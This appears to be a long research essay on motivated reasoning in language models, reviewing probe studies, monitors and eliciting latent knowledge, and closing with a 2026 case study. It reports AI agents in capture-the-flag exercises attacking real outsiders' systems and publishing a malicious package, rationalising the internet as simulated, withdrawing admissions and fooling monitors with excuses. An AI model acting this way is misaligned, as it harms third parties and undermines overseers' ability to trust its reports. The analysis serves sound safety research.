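In the main design of this experiment, the model names its choice before considering the principles, so it then justifies a decision it has already made. It is less clear what the model believes afterwards. Howe and Carroll describe motivated reasoning as a case where a model "thinks what it wants to think", and say that it could sincerely believe its distorted reasoning. But they didn't ask the trained models, outside the task, whether their recommendations complied with the principles.

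Another part of the study gives some indirect evidence. Howe and Carroll used the original Llama 3 8B, without their training, as a monitor. They showed it the principles and a trained model's answer and asked whether the answer complied, first without the model's reasoning and then with it. As training continued, there were more cases where the monitor correctly flagged a violation from the answer alone but approved the answer after reading the reasoning. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, there were never more than two such cases out of 60.

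The Llama monitor is effectively a fresh copy of the model with no preference to satisfy. In the cases it first judged correctly, a model of this size could tell that the answer broke the principles, so incompetence is a poor explanation for the trained model's claim that it complied. The excuses also persuaded the monitor. If they can persuade a copy without the preference, they could presumably persuade the model that wrote them. This makes it plausible that the trained model's belief changed, but the excuses might have fooled the monitor just as well if the model was lying.

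The experiment has other limits. Howe and Carroll did each training run only once, so they report no error bars, and they left out many other runs and prompt variations they tried. Every example in their training data conflicted with the later principles, and they doubt a leading developer would train a model on such data. They don't know whether a data set with 5 per cent of such examples would cause the same problem 5 per cent of the time or not at all.

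### Passing the habit on

Companies often train one model to imitate another's outputs, a process called distillation. If rewards taught the first model motivated reasoning, the second might learn it without receiving those rewards. Koghuashvili (2026) reports this effect in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The teacher was a version of the model Qwen3.5-9B that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes rationalised its choices. This teacher and the ordinary Qwen3.5-9B each wrote three sets of training data, which included their reasoning as well as their answers:

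- dilemmas in which the model could choose either option;
- dilemmas in which a rule required the guaranteed option;
- a mixture of 90 per cent everyday tasks and 10 per cent dilemmas with that rule.

Koghuashvili trained six copies of the ordinary model on this material. Students of the motivated teacher could learn to rationalise breaking the rule, even from data in which no answer would have broken a rule. Two models from other families, Gemma 4 12B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, also learned the habit.

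The result for students trained on dilemmas without a rule is the most surprising, because they had no examples of rule-breaking to copy. They may have picked up the teacher's preference for gambles and then, when they met the rule, made excuses for the same reason as Howe and Carroll's models. Or they may have learned the teacher's way of arguing, which favours gambles regardless of the instructions. One could test these explanations by training a student on the teacher's final answers without the reasoning. If it still made excuses, the preference alone would be enough to cause them.

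Neither possibility requires the students to believe what they write. Distillation rewards a student for reproducing the teacher's text, and a student can learn to write one-sided arguments without being persuaded by them. To find out whether the students' beliefs had changed, researchers would have to test whether the students also misjudged the odds of a gamble when they weren't recommending anything.

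### Changing an answer to match a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied a simpler situation. They asked models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a particular answer. Suppose a model chooses A when there is no hint. Its response to a hint normally falls into one of three categories:

- **Motivated:** the hint suggests B, and the model switches to B.
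- **Resistant:** the hint suggests B, and the model stays with A.
- **Aligned:** the hint suggests A, and the model chooses A as before.

Mirtaheri and Belkin tested Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on questions from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. For every question, they tried a hint towards each possible answer. Some hints said that an expert had chosen the answer. Others marked it as correct in a tag, a label that computers use to organise text. In a third version, the conversation made it look as though the model had already given that answer, and the user asked it to explain its reasoning.

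This third kind of hint changed the most answers and the tags changed the fewest. The models switched more often on common-sense questions than on algebra, where it is easier to prove a suggested answer wrong. They rarely switched to an answer the hint had not suggested, so the hints did more than make their answers more random.

When a model agrees with a hint, its reasoning may not show whether the hint changed its answer. On one science question, Qwen chose A without a hint and B when a tag marked B as correct, then defended B without mentioning the tag. Mirtaheri and Belkin had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, read the reasoning, and it didn't detect the hint's influence, but a probe trained on Qwen's activations did.

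Mirtaheri and Belkin trained such probes at two points, before and after a model wrote its reasoning. The early probes were trained to predict whether the model would switch to the hinted answer, and they scored between 65 and 82 per cent across the models, benchmarks and types of hint. This score is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen motivated case above a randomly chosen case of another kind, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On the narrower task of separating motivated from aligned cases, the early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, which was given the entire chain of thought. The later probes did better than GPT-5 nano, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. A stronger monitor than GPT-5 nano might have narrowed the gap, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did when it replaced Llama as Howe and Carroll's monitor.

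Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which answer the hint had named. For Qwen on general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, the best probes were 99 per cent accurate at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance level of 25 per cent in the middle, and 95 per cent accurate at the end. The reasoning never mentioned the hint. Probes could also recover the hint at the end when the model rejected it, so the information must have survived separately from the answer the model was about to give. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* reports similar results for an older Qwen model, including that probes can predict early in the reasoning whether the model will follow a hint.

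Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that a model may commit to the hinted answer early and then write a justification. The early probes fit this explanation, but they could also succeed if the model were still undecided, by detecting that it is unsure and therefore more likely to change its answer as it reasons. One could test this by replacing part of the reasoning with a sound argument for the original answer. A model that had already decided should usually give the hinted answer anyway.

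### When following a hint is reasonable

A "motivated" switch in this experiment can be perfectly good reasoning. Suppose a model gives answer A a credence of 0.4, B 0.3, and C and D 0.15 each. It then learns that an expert chose B. If such experts are right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over the other three answers, the model's credence in B should become

0.3 × 0.8/(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2/3) ≈ 0.84

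The model should switch to B. If it then defends B without mentioning the expert, it has left out its main reason, which is a fault in its explanation, not its belief. An assertion-level norm requiring the model to disclose what influenced its answer would cover this omission.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models give a hint the weight its source deserves. They told models from three open model families that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was right. One small Qwen model wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." Hints still shifted the models' answers even when the prompt said that the source was inaccurate or warned the model not to trust it.

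A dog's opinion on a general-knowledge question is not evidence, so it should leave the odds unchanged. Guo and colleagues found instead that a hint added a roughly constant amount, on average, to the logarithm of the odds of the hinted answer, which amounts to multiplying the odds by a constant factor. The simple model of wishful thinking has the same form, with a wish in place of the hint. Finding that a model's odds are too high therefore doesn't show that it wanted the answer to be true, because it may just defer to whatever it reads.

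These results make it harder to defend the switches as sensible trust in experts, at least for small models. They still don't show whether the models' beliefs changed. The answer probabilities measure what a model is likely to say, and a model could have learned to go along with a suggestion while representing another answer as correct. Probes at the end of reasoning can partly predict whether a model would have answered differently without the hint, which suggests that some trace of its independent judgment may have survived the switch.

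### Reasoning in character

Mirtaheri and Belkin connect their work to a study by Dash and colleagues. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025) reports that models told to take on a persona can show biases like those of people. This does not establish that the model's beliefs have changed, because a model that plays a partisan convincingly should reason like one. The test is whether the character's judgments still guide the model's own decisions after the role-play ends.

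Language models may not show the human pattern of motivated reasoning unless they are given a persona. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of people and found that the models' behaviour did not match the human results. In another condition, some of the models had to give their reasoning before answering. The study distinguishes this from having to justify an answer, since someone can explain how they reached a view without expecting to defend it. This distinction matters to developers who hope that making a model write out its reasoning will by itself make the reasoning more careful.

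Models may still engage in motivated reasoning even though the experiments failed to reproduce the human pattern. A model has no party loyalty unless its training or instructions supply it, so studies of political bias may be testing for motives that it lacks. An agent trained with rewards for finishing tasks might have a different motive, which would need a different test.

### Comparing the definitions

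These experiments define "motivated" differently. For three of them, the table gives a case that fits the definition but isn't motivated reasoning in the usual sense, and a real case that the definition would miss.

| Study | What counts as motivated | Wrongly included | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and Carroll | Reasoning that a judge thinks is working towards a preferred answer | Clumsy reasoning by a model that misunderstood the principles | Excuses good enough to convince the judge |
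| Mirtaheri and Belkin | Switching to the answer that a hint suggests | Trusting a reliable expert | A bias that was already present without the hint |
| Koghuashvili | Rationalising the choice of a gamble when a rule forbids it | Imitating a teacher's excuses without sharing its preference | A biased estimate of the odds that breaks no rule |

The biased coding agent would be easy to overlook under all three. Its claim that the failed test was a fluke might satisfy a judge, nobody gave it a hint, and it broke no explicit rule. Its reasoning is motivated because it would have read the same log differently if it had not been close to finishing.

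Kunda's caffeine study isolated this kind of influence by giving the same article to people with different stakes in its conclusion. Mirtaheri and Belkin gave the model hints, which can be evidence, so they changed the information it received. They also gave it no obvious stake in any answer. Howe and Carroll came closer to isolating the influence because their training gave the models opposite preferences, but it also gave them opposite principles, so the two groups never had to judge the same thing.

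A small change to that experiment could give clearer evidence about what the model believes. Researchers could train one copy of a model to prefer gambles and another to prefer guaranteed outcomes, then show both the same principles and the same recommendations, which neither copy wrote. They would ask each copy whether each recommendation complies with the principles, and reward it only for being right. If the copy that prefers gambles approved more of the gambles that broke the principles, its training would have distorted its judgment as well as its advice. If both copies correctly rejected those gambles, but the first still made excuses when recommending gambles of its own, the excuses would look more like attempts to hide that it believed its choice was wrong.

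## What probes for latent knowledge can show about belief

A rule about a model's beliefs is hard to enforce unless someone can find out what the model believes without taking its word for it. One option is to ask the same question in a neutral setting, as Ren and colleagues did for MASK. But that happens in a separate conversation, so it can't show whether the model still held the belief under pressure. A probe might show this, because it reads the model's activations while the model makes the statement.

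### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond. It predicts what a security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. But a video can look good either because the diamond is safe or because someone has tampered with the camera. An AI that accurately predicts the second kind of video must in some sense have worked out that the tampering will happen. This is latent knowledge, information that an AI carries internally and may not report. The problem is how to train the AI to report it.

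The obvious method is to ask questions in cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, reward correct replies, and hope that the model also answers correctly in harder cases. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different models would do equally well in this training. The "direct translator" reports what it has worked out about the room. The "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from watching the video. They give the same answers until the diamond disappears in a way people can't see, and then only the direct translator reports that it's gone. If people make mistakes in grading, training will favour the human simulator, because it makes the same mistakes.

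Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, an engineer trains an agent to judge whether code is correct and rewards it when its verdict matches hers. If she makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, any agent that earns as much reward as possible will predict her verdicts instead of judging the code. Even if she makes no mistakes during training, the agent may still learn to predict her verdicts, in which case it will approve bugs too subtle for her to see.

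The second result shows only that this can happen, not how often it will. It also covers only training methods that don't favor one agent over another that is equally capable. A method that examined an agent's internal workings could favor one, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which study those workings, to provide feedback.

Solving this problem would not be enough to enforce a belief-level norm. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. The biased coding agent's report that its fix works is honest by that definition, because the agent believes it. A developer who could reliably elicit the agent's belief would still have to check whether the belief was well founded.

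### Truth probes and contrast-consistent search

The simplest truth probes are supervised, which means that researchers train them on examples with known answers:

1. Collect statements that people know to be true or false, such as "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are reptiles".
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer of the network, usually at the end of the statement.
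3. Fit a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the statement is true. Adjust the weights until the probabilities match the known answers as well as possible.
4. Test the probe on statements about other subjects.

The model itself does not change. If **a** is the list of activations, **w** the list of weights and *b* a constant, the probe's estimate is

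*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(**w**·**a** + *b*))

The answer such probes indicate can differ from what the model writes. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Even then, probes usually indicated the right answer, especially in the middle layers of the network.

A supervised probe is trained on labels that people supply, so it could learn to detect what people think is true, much as the human simulator does. Levinstein and Herrmann doubted on empirical and conceptual grounds that probes could serve as lie detectors. A probe can also be accurate without tracking truth if true sentences share some other feature.

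Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a claim and its negation should have probabilities that sum to one. They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and wrote two versions, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". They recorded the activations for both, and subtracted the average for each answer so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the word "Yes". Then they looked for weights that made the following penalty as small as possible, where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probe's probabilities for the two versions:

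[*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities sum to one, but a probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to everything. The second term penalises this by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas one that gives 0.5 to both has a penalty of 0.25.

Averaged over five models, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a supervised probe. When Burns and colleagues first showed one model, UnifiedQA, a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the method's accuracy did not fall. The method sorts answers into two groups without showing which group is true, so Burns and colleagues scored it on whichever labelling gave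 the higher accuracy.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, then showed that the penalty is not specific to truth. A probe can get a penalty of exactly zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana". The probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" whenever the property is present, and the reverse whenever it is absent.

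This also happened in practice. Farquhar and colleagues asked a large model whether film reviews were positive, and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many probes perfectly identified the added word. In another version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and said whether she thought the review was positive. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. The activations also contained information about the review itself, but Alice's opinion was more prominent.

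Williams and colleagues mention the old philosophical question of what makes a representation stand for cats rather than cat-shaped things. The same question arises for a probe, since the representation it finds might stand for truth or for something that usually accompanies truth. Farquhar and colleagues expected that more sophisticated methods would also have trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character in its text believes.

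### Knowledge that models don't use

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know more than they express. They asked three small open models about 1,700 facts that are hard to guess, such as who a person married or which label released a record. For each question, they collected right and wrong answers and calculated how often a scoring method ranked a right answer above a wrong one. If a method ranked the right answer above three out of four wrong ones, it gave the model a knowledge score of 0.75 for that fact. They compared two methods, one using the model's output probabilities and the other using a probe trained on other facts.

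The probe found more knowledge in every model. The average relative gap was 40 per cent (for example, ranking 70 per cent of pairs correctly instead of 50), with a range from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. On 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Nobody pressured these models to lie, so a difference between a model's output and a probe's result is not enough to establish deception.

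It is also doubtful that all this hidden knowledge amounts to belief, because an answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts doesn't seem to guide much of what the model says. The model resembles a student who can't recall a name but would recognise it in a list.

### *Telling FIBS*

Probes have become much better since then. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a set of 163,016 transcripts for training probes to detect knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. The training examples are "contextual" falsehoods, which contradict something established earlier in the transcript, such as the result of a test. Researchers can label these without checking what a particular model believes. The harder task was to detect "introspective" falsehoods, which nobody could identify from the transcript alone.

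Hollinsworth and colleagues use a probe on an agent by adding a question after the agent has acted, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer "No" for the agent and record the probe's score, then do the same with "Yes". The difference between the scores indicates whether "No" would be a lie.

They tested this on agents given an ordinary task and secret instructions to do something else as well. In one set of environments, SHADE-Arena, their strongest probe scored 98.7 per cent and the best monitor that read only the agent's actions scored 97.7 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The probe's advantage was larger when they allowed few false alarms. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, the best probe for one large Qwen model flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the sabotage than a monitor built on another large model, Kimi K3.

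This is good evidence that probes can catch an agent that knows it is doing something it shouldn't. The biased coding agent lacks that knowledge, so the introspective tests are more relevant to it.

In one of them, two models deny in the same words that they have a hidden goal, but only one is lying. A probe distinguished the lie from the honest denial with a score of 99.5 per cent. It did less well with some other hidden goals. Across eight such models, five of the scores were between 90.4 and 99.7 per cent. Comparing the probabilities each model assigned to an admission and a denial worked about as well, with a median of 91.3 per cent against 90.8 for the probe. For these models, then, the activations added little to the information in the output probabilities.

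Another test used politically sensitive questions that models developed in China are known to answer falsely. Every type of probe separated false answers from truthful ones with a score of at least 98 per cent, except on the smallest model. This suggests that training had changed what these models said more than what they believed. But the false answers also read differently from the truthful ones, so the probes might have detected an official tone rather than falsehood.

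The third test comes closest to motivated reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, and then gave it an answer key with a different answer. When the model switched, they counted its answer as deceptive. The larger Qwen models scored near the maximum on this test. But the researchers probed for whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. "Yes" is false for any model that switched because of the key, including one that sincerely decided the key was right. The test therefore shows that a probe can detect an undisclosed influence, but not that the model disbelieved its new answer.

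### Readings that change during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a truth probe on Gemma 3 27B and applied it at different points in conversations. They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. Within a few exchanges, the probe classified false answers as true. The probe may have learned only to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a better one, with opposite-day examples included, that had to identify the truth whichever way the model was answering.

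In one scripted conversation, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. By the end, the better probe also tended to classify false claims about these subjects as true and true ones as false. The model answered every question on the topic wrongly, compared with 77.8 per cent correctly without the conversation. But it still answered 95 per cent of general factual questions correctly, and the probe continued to work on those. A developer who tested the probe halfway through with basic science questions would therefore have concluded that it was reliable.

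Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role in the conversation rather than changing its beliefs. When the model took both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the probe's reading flipped with each change of side. The readings also flipped when the conversation was a script written by a different model. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the model was clearly telling as fiction, had little effect on the readings.

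The two-sided argument is the most persuasive of these results, because a belief shouldn't reverse every time the speaker switches roles. It shows that a probe's reading can change with the model's role, but not that every such change is role-play. The distinction between role-play and belief may fade when a model keeps to one role through hours of work and acts as the role requires. The effect was also stronger in larger models, so we can't assume that it will disappear as models improve.

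Hollinsworth and colleagues found something similar in a model they had trained to steer business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to deny doing so. Their probe identified the model's false denials to business customers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 2 per cent of the denials to free users, whom the model did not steer. They suggest that the persona that talks to free users might be said to believe that it has no hidden goal, which is arguably true of that persona.

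### Implanted beliefs

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave models false beliefs on purpose and tested how deep they went. One false fact was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tried to implant such facts with persuasive prompts, with direct edits to the network, and with training on 40,000 synthetic documents written as though the fact were true. Then they tested the models in three ways:

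- Generality: does the model use the fact in related work, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget?
- Robustness: does it stick to the fact when another model argues against it, or when the researchers tell it that its training included something false?
- Internal representation: does a truth probe classify the implanted claim as true?

Direct edits did badly throughout. Prompted models used the false fact in their work but often abandoned it when challenged. Models trained on documents mostly kept using the false fact when challenged, except when it was absurd. Giving one of these models more time to think made almost no difference. Its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but its final answer was still the false figure, 450°F.

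An ordinary truth probe, though, usually classified the false fact as true and the real one as false in both the prompted and the trained models. Slocum and colleagues conclude from the other tests that the prompted models didn't genuinely believe the false fact. If they are right, a truth probe can give the same reading for a belief and for a premise that the model has merely accepted. That makes belief-level norms harder to apply, because they need to distinguish the two.

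They also trained a stricter probe on a smaller model, looking for any single pattern that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented details of recent events. Even when the probe succeeded, this may not show that the model disbelieved the falsehoods. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that difference.

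Some implanted beliefs also depended on what the model was asked. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it. A single probe reading would be a poor summary of what this model believed.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to turn prompted premises into something more like beliefs. They trained a small Qwen model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in a marked part of the prompt, then tested it on new facts. Before training, when the model's answer agreed with a new fact, it almost always attributed the fact to the prompt, which is roughly how an agent working from an accepted premise should behave. After training on 10,000 facts, it treated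 new ones as its own knowledge in 86 per cent of answers to simple questions, up from 9 per cent. It still abandoned them under pressure more easily than models trained on a single fact.

They also used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely. When the prompt contained a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the original model but hardly surfaced in the trained model.

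This could become a way to distinguish a premise from a belief, at least where the premise contradicts something the model knows. But in the main comparison, the original model was processing text that the trained model had written. It may have been registering disagreement with that text rather than working from a premise it doubted. The result was similar when the models only read the prompt, but neither had yet relied on the fact. Sutradhar and Roger also caution that their behavioural measure became harder to trust once they had rewarded the model for scoring well on it.

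### When the report and the probe disagree

If the coding agent reports that its fix works, but a probe indicates that the agent represents the fix as broken, the agent may be lying. But a developer should first consider how often the probe is wrong. In the test where two models made the same denial, the probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials. If it did equally well on coding reports, and 1 report in 100 was a lie, then out of 10,000 reports it would flag 94 lies and 297 honest reports, so only 24 per cent of the flagged reports would be lies.

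The probe may also be accurately detecting something other than the model's belief. If a reviewer wrote in the log that the fix would never work, the probe could be detecting the reviewer's opinion, as Farquhar and colleagues' probes detected Alice's. Researchers can test this by changing the reviewer's comment while keeping the test results the same.

An agent playing a role may praise the fix while representing it as broken, perhaps in a sales demonstration the programmer asked for. The same can happen if the programmer tells it to assume that the fix works while it writes the release notes. Neither agent is lying, and the developer can confirm this by asking again outside the role or without the assumption. The probe's reading won't always differ from what the agent says in these cases, since roles and prompts can change that reading too.

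The agent may also carry the information without using it, as Gekhman and colleagues' models did. Calling the representation a belief would then be hard to justify, because it fails Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, which researchers can test by altering the representation.

A lie becomes the best explanation when the agent stood to gain from the report and its other decisions fit the probe's result, for instance if it avoids building on the fix.

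### When they agree on a falsehood

An agent that has fully deceived itself is harder to catch. The biased agent says that the fix works and builds on it, and the probe indicates that the agent represents the fix as working. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can be only as accurate as the model's own beliefs.

A probe trained on contextual falsehoods might flag the report anyway, because the report contradicts the failed test in the log. That would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show that the agent knew the report was false.

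The probe would give the same reading for a careful agent whose tests didn't cover the bug. To distinguish that agent from the biased one, a developer needs to know what evidence the agent had, what that evidence supported, and whether the agent would have interpreted it differently if it had nothing to gain.

She can answer the first of these from the log. For the others, she can vary the agent's stake while keeping the evidence fixed, and use the probe's readings instead of the agent's reported probabilities. Suppose the reading after the failed test is 0.2 for a copy that has just started its task and 0.6 for a copy that is nearly finished. An agent that was only lying should have a low reading in both cases, whatever it reported. She can also take a reading after each step of the reasoning to find out where the two copies diverged.

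One objection, suggested by the work of Lampinen and colleagues, is that being nearly finished might distort the probe's readings without changing the agent's belief. General knowledge questions would not reveal this. A better control is a colleague's fix with an identical test failure, placed in the same log. If the probe reads 0.2 for the colleague's fix and 0.6 for the nearly finished agent's own, a general distortion can't explain the difference.

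The agent's activations may also contain traces of what influenced it. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes could recover a hint that the model's reasoning never mentioned. But a probe that detects how close the agent is to finishing would not show that this influenced its confidence in the fix, since a careful agent would keep track of its progress too. Researchers would have to change that information in the activations and see whether the agent's confidence changed.

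Models with implanted beliefs would be useful for testing any proposed detector of self-deception. A model that learned the wrong baking temperature from thousands of consistent documents is mistaken but had no motive to be. If a detector flags both this model and the biased agent, it is only detecting false beliefs. Challenging the two models in conversation might not distinguish them, because a well-implanted belief can survive an argument, and a motivated one may too.

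Even a clear difference between the probe readings for the agent's own fix and its colleague's would not prove that the agent was biased. The agent knows what it changed and why, so it may have good reason to trust its own work more. To rule this out, the developer has to check whether, after similar past failures, the agent's fixes worked more often than its colleague's.

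## The 2026 Claude security incidents: lie, biased belief or working premise?

In 2026, researchers tried several of these tests on agents that had caused real harm. During capture-the-flag exercises, Claude models had attacked computers belonging to people who had nothing to do with the exercises. In such an exercise, a model has to break into a fictional organisation's system and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them.

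Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then got into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a stranger's system after its own target shut down. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Anthropic later discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into an outsider's system in January.

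Throughout its run, Mythos 5 wrote in its chain of thought that the internet it had reached was simulated. It may have known the internet was real and lied, talked itself into believing what it wrote, or treated the claim as a working premise without caring much whether it was true.

### Anthropic's two accounts

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed most of what happened to a false belief. The models believed, "arguably reasonably", that real systems were part of the exercise, because the prompt had told them there was no internet access. A capture-the-flag exercise involves attacking something, so the models were doing what the company had asked. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model and connects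 it to its tools).

Some details in the July account already did not fit this well. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. But companies use models after their training data ends, so a model should expect to see dates later than its training data in the real world too.

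On 9 September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that changed its diagnosis to two alignment problems. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. The company also said it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude said it believed.

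The September assessment therefore also used other methods. Anthropic's researchers replayed the transcripts from chosen points, sometimes after editing the evidence, and recorded what the model did next. They interrupted the replays with questions and examined the model's activations.

### How Mythos 5 read its evidence

The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. They showed fresh copies of the model each result that its tools had returned during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79 per cent of these results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for only three, about 1 per cent. It had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27 per cent.

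This comparison makes incompetence a poor explanation, but it overstates the bias. The fresh copies were asked about realism, whereas the original model was not and could leave the subject out. The original had also been told in its prompt that there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to doubt signs of access.

The more evidence the model saw that the internet was real, the less doubt the prompt could justify. Suppose the prompt warranted a credence of 0.99 that everything was simulated, and each sign of realism was three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One sign would raise the credence that the internet was real from 0.01 to only about 0.03. Five independent signs would multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, raising it to about 0.71. The right figure might have been lower, because an elaborate simulation could produce many such signs at once, so they were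 not fully independent. But the model should still have grown more doubtful over the run that everything was simulated.

The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, about 70 actions into a run of nearly 1,900, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88 per cent of answers. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package.

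It then rose to about 40 per cent after the software replaced the model's long history with a summary, a routine step in long tasks. Nothing external had changed, so the model's record of its actions and thoughts seems to have been suppressing the doubts, although an earlier summary had the opposite effect.

Another experiment suggests that this record affected the model's actions too. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but 40 per cent of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it contributed to the biased reading of the evidence.

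However, a model that tends to agree with whatever it has already written would drift in the same way even if it had no stake in the conclusion, so momentum is not quite a motive. Only one comparison in the incident tests came close to varying the stake. Mythos 5 acknowledged real-world effects in 13 per cent of answers given just after a dangerous action and 17 per cent of those given after a harmless one. The difference is in the direction one would expect from a model with something to excuse, but it is small.

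Developers train models largely in simulated environments, so the bias may instead be a learned habit of assuming a simulation whenever the model is unsure. To distinguish this habit from motivated reasoning, researchers could set a task that the model can finish only if its surroundings are real. A model with the habit would still call them simulated, while a motivated one should start to judge them real.

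### What it said and what it did

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less. The researchers tested this by replaying its run from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. In the unedited replays, the model said about 11 per cent of the time that its target might be real. When they added evidence of a real system, this rose to 88 per cent. The model acted outside its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, about 45 per cent of the time in both cases. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

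Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent reveals no belief about a claim if it would act the same way whatever it observed about that claim. Mythos 5 came close to this. In the original run, it had also responded five times to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way. Those steps were practical rather than harmful, so the remarks are only weak evidence that it was indifferent to harm. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real, which Anthropic calls negligent.

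But the model did respond when the researchers added a line stating outright that the computer it had reached was a live one on the public internet. In these replays it never published the package by the original route, and in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

This result fits a biased belief or a working premise better than it fits a lie. A motivated reasoner should stop when it runs out of excuses, and an agent working from a premise should stop when someone withdraws the premise. A lying model would already have known the truth and learned nothing from being told, though it might still have stopped once it had lost its cover story.

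### Whether it was lying

Changing the audience is a more direct test for lying. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers when the researchers asked in the ordinary way, and in 27 per cent when they described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Some of its public denials may therefore have been insincere. The test does not show that most were, since the model still denied any harm in 73 per cent of the private notes. It may have kept denying harm because it doubted that the notes were private, or the offer of privacy may have prompted it to invent a confession. Anthropic also found that the model's answers varied with other changes in the phrasing of the question.

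The model also contradicted itself. In one replay, the researchers asked for the probability that its target was real infrastructure belonging to a third party, and it answered 5 per cent. When they asked why it was going ahead, it replied that 5 had been "a lazy hedge" and that the real figure was 1 to 2 per cent or less. Across cases where the model had admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent and stopped or reduced its activity in only 7 per cent.

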